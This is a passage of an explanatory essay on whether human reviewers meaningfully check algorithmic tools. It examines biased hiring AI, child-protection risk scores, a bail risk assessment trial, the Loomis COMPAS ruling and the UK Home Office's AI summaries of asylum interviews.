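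Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Answers from 13 volunteers cannot be generalised to a whole profession, but they suggest that reviewers may knowingly let discrimination through if they think the biased recommendation is profitable and nobody has told them that stopping it is part of their job.

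### How a reviewer's approval hides the bias

Norton notes that most organisations respond to critics' concerns about bias in hiring software by pointing to human review. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They add that decisions shared between people and AI often receive less scrutiny than those an AI makes alone, and many legal limits on automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved.

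A company might have 400 White and 400 non-White applicants, all equally qualified for high-status jobs. If its reviewers behaved like the participants in the American experiment, they would select about 300 from each group for interview when working without AI. With a system that strongly favoured White applicants, they would select about 380 White and 220 non-White applicants. The company's records would show that a person had read every CV and made every choice.

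A rejected applicant who asked why might be told that another candidate had more relevant experience. That could be true, since similar CVs still differ in their details, and the reviewer might sincerely believe it was his reason. But he would probably have found an equally good reason to choose the applicant if the AI had recommended it. His explanation makes the rejection look like his own assessment of the two candidates, so the applicant has no reason to ask about the software.

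The company's managers may also take the reviewers' agreement with the AI as evidence that the system is fair, even though the reviewers are following its advice. If developers later train a new system on the choices reviewers approved, they will treat the old system's bias as human judgement.

The company in this example could reasonably have chosen either candidate, so no single decision is obviously wrong. To detect the discrimination, someone has to compare many decisions, preferably with others that reviewers made without the AI. Even then, people may disagree about what result would have been fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that someone overseeing hiring software in the EU should apply non-discrimination law rather than the developer's statistical measure of fairness. Under that law, judges have relied more on context and intuition than on statistics to identify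 discrimination, which makes it harder to establish that an AI unduly influenced a decision.

A reviewer who chooses between two similar CVs and has no sign that the system is biased has done little wrong. The company has all the records and can compare them, so it should answer to the applicants for the pattern. But if the system recommends only White candidates for one job after another, the reviewer has evidence that something is wrong, and he is at fault if he keeps approving its choices without telling anyone.

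### Whether a bias test or scepticism helps

Some employers try to make staff aware of their own prejudices with an implicit association test. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone links, for example, White people with high status. In the American experiment, participants took such a test before shortlisting candidates in half of the task orders and afterwards in the other half. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can increase the selection of candidates who do not fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

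The 13% figure is only a trend, because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant. The order of the tasks did have a significant overall effect on how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs. The paper reports no significant evidence that the test changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have made their choices less stereotypical in general without helping them resist a biased system. Participants' test scores did not help predict their decisions either, so Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might work as well, but they did not try any. Participants also took the five-minute test in the same session as the shortlisting, whereas an employee might attend bias training once a year.

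Scepticism about the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When the system strongly favoured non-White men for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor chose a White majority about 45 percentage points less often than without it. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices shifted by an average of 4 points when a strong bias matched common stereotypes and 49 points when an equally strong bias went against them.

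This is almost the opposite of selective adherence. These participants seem to have recognised and resisted the kind of discrimination they had heard about, while missing a bias they did not expect. They gave their opinions of the AI after making their choices, so those opinions may partly be rationalisations. But the pattern fits an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates, cited by Wilson and colleagues, in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations when they noticed the recommendations were biased. Training reviewers to recognise familiar stereotypes may therefore do little against a system that marks people down for something less obvious, such as a gap in employment or their postcode.

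The evidence that awareness helps is encouraging but thin. It consists mainly of a survey taken just after a national scandal and a trend in an online experiment, and no real applicant's job depended on the answers. Child-protection workers and judges, by contrast, have used risk scores in decisions with serious consequences for families and defendants.

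## Child-protection screeners and bail judges shown risk scores

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and they cannot visit every family. A screener decides, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or leave the family alone ("screening out"). A mistake can leave a child with a violent adult or send an investigator to the home of parents who have done nothing wrong. Judges who set bail can also err in either direction. Both groups have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study decisions that had real consequences.

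### The Allegheny County score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each child named in a call, the tool uses county records to predict whether the agency will place the child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the family.

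If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still screen the family out with a supervisor's approval. Screeners also know what the caller alleged and can search the records, which hold hundreds of items about the children and adults involved.

The tool's developers, like those of the system in Ms Hale's case, chose to predict an outcome that existing records contain. The agency has some discretion over placements, so the score partly predicts what the agency will do as well as what will happen to the child. A family may score higher because officials have watched it closely for years.

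### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database errors had set some of the tool's inputs to zero. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether screeners followed wrong scores, because showing them wrong scores deliberately would have been unethical. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the agency to investigate.

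| Families | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All, before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the launch | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the launch | 71% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Screeners seem to have paid attention to the tool, since they investigated more of the highest-risk families after it was introduced. But they screened out about a third of the families it labeled as mandatory to investigate, and did so more often when the label was wrong.

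Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The agency then offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the others, which suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Below the top range, screeners investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. The 57% rate for wrongly labelled families is also well above the overall 45%. Many of those families may have had correct scores just below the cut-off, but some screeners may have followed the label or wanted to avoid asking a supervisor.

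The screeners may not have noticed that the displayed scores were wrong. The correct score came from records they could read, so a screener who ignored the displayed score and relied on those records would also have made decisions that fit the correct score better than the displayed one. Either way, screeners avoided many of the errors that automation bias would have produced, but the study is better evidence that they used other information than that they could recognise a faulty score.

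### A randomised trial in Colorado

A similar tool in a large Colorado county had no mandatory label. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied 4,681 children there. The county randomly assigned each child's score to be shown or withheld when a team discussed the case. Teams of about five workers had to agree on each decision. They heard the whole allegation read aloud before someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score.

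The score predicted whether the agency would remove the child within two years. It came almost entirely from records the team could look up and used nothing from the current call. Workers recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The investigators who later visited families did not receive it, so their assessments were largely independent of the tool.

When teams could see the score, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though the difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them, and none of the six changed significantly on its own. The results are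 encouraging but not conclusive.

The teams achieved this by changing which children they investigated, not by investigating those with the highest scores. They investigated about 30% of reported families with or without the tool, and the rate was almost the same whatever a child's score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children teams selected with the score available, compared with 6% without it. Children the teams did not investigate also had fewer harm-related hospital visits when the score was available, although that difference was less certain.

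A high score may have prompted the team to look harder at the family's history without indicating what to do. Almost a third of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. In their notes, teams with the score more often mentioned who had custody or whether a problem was new. The benefits appeared mainly in complex cases, such as those where the team noted uncertainty or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

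Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams with the score did slightly better than this rule, even on assumptions that favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for showing workers the score than for the claim that workers with the score protect children better than the score alone would.

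Officials elsewhere followed a score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors randomly received a score or not. The paper reports that access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Reports measure safety less directly than injuries do, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the adults people had reported.

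### Whether people correct the tool's bias or the tool corrects theirs

According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that the Allegheny tool's own decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong decisions.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) instead examine how decisions in the same county changed when workers received the score. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier version of the study found that racial disparities fell. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

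These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who had no tool. For example, among equally risky families, workers without a score might investigate Black families 12 percentage points more often than white ones, while the score alone would produce a gap of 20 points and workers with the score a gap of nine. Workers using the tool would then be less biased than either the workers or the tool alone.

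The Colorado trial shows a similar pattern. Without the score, teams investigated Black children in the lower half of predicted risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children at similar risk. When teams saw the score, the gap nearly disappeared. But only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without it.

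Grimon and Mills are less certain that the tool narrowed gaps in the harm children suffered. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in those gaps, but they later traced that result to a software error. The corrected estimates still suggest smaller gaps but are not statistically significant.

A tool can also narrow one gap while widening another. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) analysed more than a million investigations in 121 counties. Where agencies adopted risk tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among poor children. Reviewers who looked only for racial bias would have missed the increase among poor children.

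### A bail judge with and without the score

At a first court appearance in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. Someone who cannot pay stays in jail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Its formula uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second formula uses the ratings to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge may reject the recommendation.

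For two and a half years, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a trial in which the judge received the PSA in a random half of eligible cases. Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

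Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used slightly updated data. Their counts give the following comparison.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
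| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in three cases out of four when shown it, so the right-hand column alone overstates the PSA's influence. Showing the recommendation removed fewer than a fifth of the disagreements. That seems a smaller effect than the AI's figure had on the pathologists, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, so the PSA affected who had to pay more than how many people did.

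### Measuring errors that nobody can observe

Researchers can't tell whether the judge was right to demand cash, because they can't observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. If he stays in jail and commits no robbery, that doesn't show whether he would have committed one if released. If he pays and goes free, the risk of losing his money may affect how he behaves. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see.

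Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to address the missing outcomes for people who did not get a signature bond. Suppose the judge sees PSA risk scores for one group of 1,000 people but not for another, and gives 750 people in each group a signature bond. Without the scores, 600 of the 750 return to court and 150 do not. With the scores, 610 return and 140 do not. The researchers cannot see how many of the other 250 in each group would have returned on a signature bond.

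Because chance decided who went into each group, about the same total number in each would have returned if everyone had received a signature bond. If ten more of those people are among the 750 in the second group, ten fewer must be among the 250 who had to pay. The judge with the PSA has therefore made ten fewer mistaken releases and ten fewer unnecessary demands for cash. In general:

change in errors = change in releases that go wrong − change in releases that go well

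In the example, this is (140 − 150) − (610 − 600) = −20. The researchers know that errors fell by 20 without knowing how many errors the judge made in either group. The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant about his score and he behaved differently as a result, the calculation would be wrong.

In the actual trial, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge moved slightly towards its recommendations, but this does not seem to have made the decisions more accurate.

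Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA alone never determined a defendant's bail. Some people had to pay cash although the PSA would have released them, so their behaviour on a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that were consistent with the data. Even allowing for that uncertainty, the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Following it would have tended to impose cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

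These comparisons treat unnecessary cash bail and mistaken release as equally bad. A county that worried much more about new crimes than about needless detention might accept the harsher formula. Imai and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless a county considered missed court dates and new crimes serious enough.

As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial also evaluated only one judge, so we can learn little from it about how judges differ. But its result is not unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

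Dane County began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody in January 2020, without waiting for the final results (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). County leaders heard those results four years later (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*). The officials who adopted the tool owed defendants a reason to think it would help, and the judge who received it could not have given them one.

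### The Loomis case and its warnings

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge may use such a score. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

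The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

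Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, that it assessed him by the behaviour of a group, and that it took his gender into account. The justices rejected all three arguments. They said he could check the answers about his criminal record that went into the score, and could use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong. They also accepted that using gender made the predictions more accurate.

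They did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also must not be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must carry written warnings that:

- the company keeps its method secret
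- the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has tested it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge may consider the score when asking whether an offender would be safe in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison him. These limits are hard to apply together because, for someone like Loomis, whether he would be safe in the community largely determines whether he goes to prison.

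The judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. He may have been right, since he had strong reasons for the sentence that were independent of the scores. But he had not chosen a sentence before seeing the scores, so even he could not know how much they had influenced him. The Wisconsin justices relied on his account of his own thinking, whereas the European judges in the SCHUFA case looked at how lenders generally used a score.

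Loomis's lawyer also acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who reads a high score without mentioning it is therefore less exposed to an appeal than one who discloses it.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She explained that considering it means weighing it with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. The distinction makes sense as a rule about reasons, but a judge who sincerely treats a score as one factor among many may still be anchored by it and choose a longer sentence than he otherwise would have.

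The warnings probably do little about this. The original warning in Loomis's report did not stop the judge from citing the score when he ruled out probation. Warnings also made no significant difference in the experiment that Solove and Matsumi cite. Most of the Wisconsin warnings give the judge no way to correct the number. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders does not learn whether it has done so for the defendant, or by how much. A warning that identified a specific problem, such as an arrest the tool had counted twice, would be much more useful.

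Justice Abrahamson proposed a stricter rule that would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. Judges would then have to think about the tool, and appeal courts would have a record of their reasoning to review. But judges would first need to understand it. When the justices asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked, she wrote, "few answers were available", and the majority had refused to accept a written submission from the company that made it.

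A more direct way to address anchoring would be to require judges to record a provisional sentence before they open the score, as some of the veterinary radiologists did with their diagnoses.

### When officials can depart from a score, and whether they should

The screeners and the Dane County judge quite often departed from what their tools indicated. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the Allegheny screeners could do so because they had the call and the original records and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. People who start work with the score already on the screen may never develop the same skill. The Colorado teams also knew what the score left out, had time to discuss difficult cases and faced no professional penalty for disregarding the score. No one has tested these conditions separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

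Ms Hale's reviewer has the authority to depart from her score, but he has little time and does not know what the score leaves out.

An agency can make it easier to override a risk score in one direction than in the other. In Allegheny County, a screener needs approval to leave alone a family with a very high score, but not to investigate one with a very low score. Screeners investigated around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores. The rule may protect children whose danger a tired screener would miss, but it makes extra work for a screener who wants to spare a family an investigation.

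Letting people override risk scores can also let prejudice back into their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This resembles the selective adherence that researchers looked for among Dutch civil servants, but the Kentucky decisions led to people being detained.

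Judges may also depart from recommendations because of their general attitude rather than the facts of a case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another study, from Maryland, where clerical mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly low recommendations than mistakenly high ones.

An agency therefore learns as little about the quality of review from an override rate as from an approval rate. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but staff could meet that figure by overriding the wrong 10%. An agency would learn more by comparing overrides between groups and checking what happened afterwards. Among families in Allegheny County who should have had the mandatory label, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow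 it differed by race or neighbourhood poverty in a way that would worsen existing disparities.

The screeners in Allegheny County and Colorado could compare the score with the caller's allegation and the family's records. An official who reads an AI's summary instead of the records has much less to check it against.

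## AI summaries in British asylum cases

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum in the United Kingdom qualify as refugees. Its caseworkers now have two AI tools. One summarises the interview in which a claimant explains why they fled, and the other answers questions about conditions in the country they left. Neither tool produces a score or recommendation that could sway the caseworker, but a summary can still change what the caseworker believes about the claimant.

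### How a summary can steer without recommending anything

A refugee must have a "well-founded" fear of persecution in their own country. To decide this, a caseworker must examine both what the claimant said in interviews and the situation in that country, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. Many claimants have few documents, so the outcome may depend on whether the caseworker believes them.

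In an invented case, a shopkeeper called Mr Daoud says an armed group threatened to kill him for refusing to pay. Two summaries of his interview might read as follows.

| What he said | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Two men came into the shop. He later added that a third had waited in the car. | He gave inconsistent accounts of how many men came. | Three men came, one of whom stayed in the car. |
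| He spent four months in Italy without claiming asylum, because a smuggler was holding his papers. | He spent four months in Italy without claiming asylum. | A smuggler held his papers in Italy for four months. |
| The group had killed his cousin, who also refused to pay. He said this once, near the end. | (Nothing) | The group had killed his cousin for refusing to pay. |

The transcript supports every sentence in Summary A. But a caseworker will probably doubt Mr Daoud after reading A and believe him after reading B. Summary B is selective too, since it leaves out that he did not claim asylum in Italy.

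The word "inconsistent" is the most harmful because it presents a judgment as a description of the interview. Part of the caseworker's job is to decide whether the two accounts conflict. The order of the details also matters. If Summary A opens with the four months in Italy, the caseworker already has a reason for doubt when he reaches the death threat.

A reviewer can judge a score of 80 to be too high, but a summary contains no such figure to dispute, and researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice for it. To measure a summary's influence, they would have to give caseworkers the same transcript with different summaries, or with none, and compare the decisions.

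Caseworkers also select facts when they read a transcript themselves. A tired caseworker might forget a cousin the claimant mentioned, and a good summary might remind him. A fair test would therefore compare the facts that summaries omit with those that caseworkers miss on their own. However, a tool uses the same instructions, known as the prompt, for every summary. If those instructions include looking for discrepancies, the model will look for them in every claimant's interview. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt.

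### The Home Office's two tools

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tool's purpose as reducing the mental effort of reading a case and helping caseworkers get to know it or refresh their memory of it.

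The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface. A caseworker types a question, and the tool finds and summarises relevant passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and its answers to earlier requests for country information. The Home Office says it designed the tool so that caseworkers still need to open the full document.

According to Open Rights Group's October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. A newer model might make fewer factual mistakes, but it would still have to select what to leave out.

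The policy tool adds a second layer of selection. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the country notes are themselves summaries, which the Home Office is slow to update, so the tool produces summaries of summaries. The notes had the same weaknesses when caseworkers used them without the tool. But someone who opens a whole note may come across a passage they were not looking for, while a chat tool's answer depends on the question. A caseworker who asks whether the police in Mr Daoud's country act against armed groups may get a reassuring answer about the capital. Asking whether shopkeepers in Mr Daoud's province can get protection might produce a different answer.

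### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tried both tools between May and December 2024, comparing caseworkers who had a tool with others who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

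The pilot of the summary tool had two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first and 45 in the second, with 15 in the comparison group each time. The 23-minute saving was 32% of the comparison group's review time per transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Specialists read every summary before any caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Among the users who answered the survey, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Another widely quoted figure, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, represents about six of 26 respondents.

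The summaries did not include references to the interview transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved. References would help a caseworker check a statement such as "he gave inconsistent accounts" by comparing the two passages, but they would not help with Mr Daoud's cousin, because a summary has no reference for a detail it omits.

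Users of the policy tool were more satisfied with its sources, reporting that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. However, according to the Open Rights Group, one caseworker told the Home Office that missing references had created extra checking work. The evaluation measured users' confidence in the tool's accuracy but did not report how often its answers were wrong.

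### Whether the pilot could have found an influence on decisions

The Home Office reported that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions. The evaluation's conclusion states more firmly, but on weak evidence, that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality".

Specialists removed the worst summaries, 9% of the total, before caseworkers could see them. The pilot therefore tested the tool combined with expert screening, which is different from giving caseworkers every summary the model produces. It cannot show what effect the removed summaries would have had.

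The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied on the summaries too much. None felt that a summary had influenced a decision, and they said it could not, because it did not replace any stage of the process. This suggests that the official procedure stayed the same, but people can follow a procedure and still read a transcript differently after being told that it contains inconsistencies. Caseworkers can say whether they meant to rely on a summary, but they may not notice anchoring. The same may be true of the judge in the *Loomis* case, who was sure that his sentence would have been the same without the risk score.

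The Home Office also had assessors check the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and attributed none of the failures to the tool. The evaluation does not give how many decisions they checked. Even with a large sample, the check could miss a summary's influence on the outcome, because two caseworkers can reach opposite conclusions about a claimant's honesty and each write a competent decision. A refusal based on Summary A and a grant based on Summary B might both pass.

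A better test would compare how many claims succeeded in each group. The evaluation did this for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but noted that the numbers were too small for a full test. If about half of all claims succeed, then even with all 334 and 95 cases, the success rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. The test would have missed an effect half that size, which could change the outcome for hundreds of people in an office that decides 10,000 claims.

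The time saving suggests that caseworkers changed how they read. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that caseworkers save the 23 minutes only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This may be slightly too strong, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and a caseworker returning to an interview he has already read may only need reminding. But the Home Office did not measure which pages caseworkers read or how much they remembered. If they skimmed the passages that the summary had left out, they saved time on the parts of the transcript that most needed a second look.

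The Home Office warned that the two offices in each pilot were not representative and that its methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

### The rollout and the checks on live summaries

All asylum caseworkers received the policy tool in July 2025. Open Rights Group says the summary tool followed in April 2026, but Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, described it as "not yet fully operational" in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated 28 April.

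Since the rollout, Home Office specialists have checked a sample of 203 live summaries, according to Illingworth, an academic who read the department's response to a freedom of information request. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, and the response does not account for the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, in which 30 of 56 failed.

In this sample, 22% was unfit for use according to the first verdict, and 15% (30 out of 203) according to the second review. Open Rights Group reports both rates and contrasts them with the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Even the lower rate is worrying, but the comparison with the pilot is only rough because the specialists may have applied different standards. If the 203 were chosen at random, the 15% is consistent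 with a true rate of about 10% to 20%.

The published failure rates may understate how often summaries leave out important facts, which is the problem most likely to mislead a caseworker. Under the Home Office's standard, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but as Illingworth points out, a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. Summary A omits the killing of Mr Daoud's cousin, but it would probably pass because it is easy to follow and a checker could defend each of its sentences.

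Open Rights Group also says that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the 0.3% comes from dividing the 203 checked by an estimated 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month. If the tool summarised only some of those cases, which is plausible if it was not fully operational in late April, the share checked would be higher. With 20,000 summaries, it would be about 1%. A small sample can be enough to estimate an error rate, but on either figure the specialists left almost all the summaries unchecked, so they would have missed nearly all the individual errors.

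Correcting those errors depends on the caseworkers. They can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists found 45 failures in 203 summaries, so caseworkers must either be missing most of the faults or not reporting them. The low number of reports does not prove that nobody reads the transcripts, because reporting takes time and brings caseworkers no benefit. For the same reason, the Home Office cannot treat it as a sign that the summaries are good.

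The department checks each month whether caseworkers have considered all the evidence, and ministers have pointed to this check as a safeguard. The check does not cover the AI summary, so an assessor could confirm that a caseworker had considered the evidence without noticing that the summary described it misleadingly.

In April, Norris told Parliament that expert testing of the policy tool continued after its launch. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

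There is also no clear evidence that the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing or the mix of cases could explain both changes, so they do not show that the tools slowed decisions. But the minutes saved on reading transcripts do not necessarily result in quicker decisions for claimants.

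### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

The March 2026 legal opinion's main objection is that both tools write new text instead of indexing or organising the original evidence, and may filter out facts that the caseworker has a legal duty to consider. The opinion does not argue that the law forbids AI in asylum cases, and it accepts that saving time and money is a legitimate aim for a department with a large backlog.

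The Electronic Immigration Network reports two arguments that follow from this. A caseworker who relies on the summary without reading the underlying evidence may overlook something relevant, and one who relies on an inaccurate summary may base the decision on a material error of fact. Both are established grounds for challenging an official decision, and neither requires proof of fettering. A caseworker could think carefully and independently about Mr Daoud's claim and still decide it unlawfully because nobody had mentioned the cousin.

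The opinion also assesses the tools against the government's own *AI Playbook*, which calls for meaningful human control at the right stage and proper assurance that a system works. It finds that the Home Office either falls short or gives serious cause for concern. The opinion says it is unclear how the pilot's specialists defined accuracy, or whether the flawed summaries invented facts or only described real ones poorly. The Playbook is guidance rather than legislation, so ignoring it is not automatically unlawful, and a campaign group's legal opinion is not binding. No court has yet ruled on these arguments against the tools.

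In response to press questions in October 2026, the Home Office said that trained specialists make asylum decisions, and that AI helps to process interview records and country information but does not replace them. It also said that it evaluates the tools regularly and will publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a *Guardian* report.

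Norris had already told Parliament that the summary tool was an aid to casework and that decision-makers could not use it to decide a claim. He added that the Home Office had trained all caseworkers on the policy tool before its launch and kept an auditable log of the questions they asked it. Ministers also say that caseworkers must still read all the documents.

In response to the other criticisms, the department says an independent audit would be premature while the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". It is completing entries for the government's public register of algorithms retrospectively, because development began before registration became mandatory. It has also acknowledged that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Playbook came out in February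 2025, before the full rollout of either tool.

The reply makes one strong point, that a bad summary is much less dangerous if caseworkers read every transcript in full. But a duty to read does not show that they read with an open mind, and Alsherif and Deen say that nobody requires them to check the AI's text against the original. In the pilot interviews, the 11 caseworkers believed that the summaries could not influence a decision. The government's own description of the tools fits poorly with that belief. In June 2026, Norris said that AI provides information that can "further inform choices", and information that informs a choice can also change it. If the summaries could not influence a decision, it would be hard to explain why their accuracy matters.

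According to Open Rights Group, no one had independently inspected the tools by 12 October 2026. The group wants the Home Office to request an inspection from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI). ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework* covers June to December 2025, before caseworkers received the summary tool.

### Correcting the transcript but not the summary

The Home Office does not show asylum claimants the AI's summary of their interview, so they cannot correct it as they can the interview record. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim".

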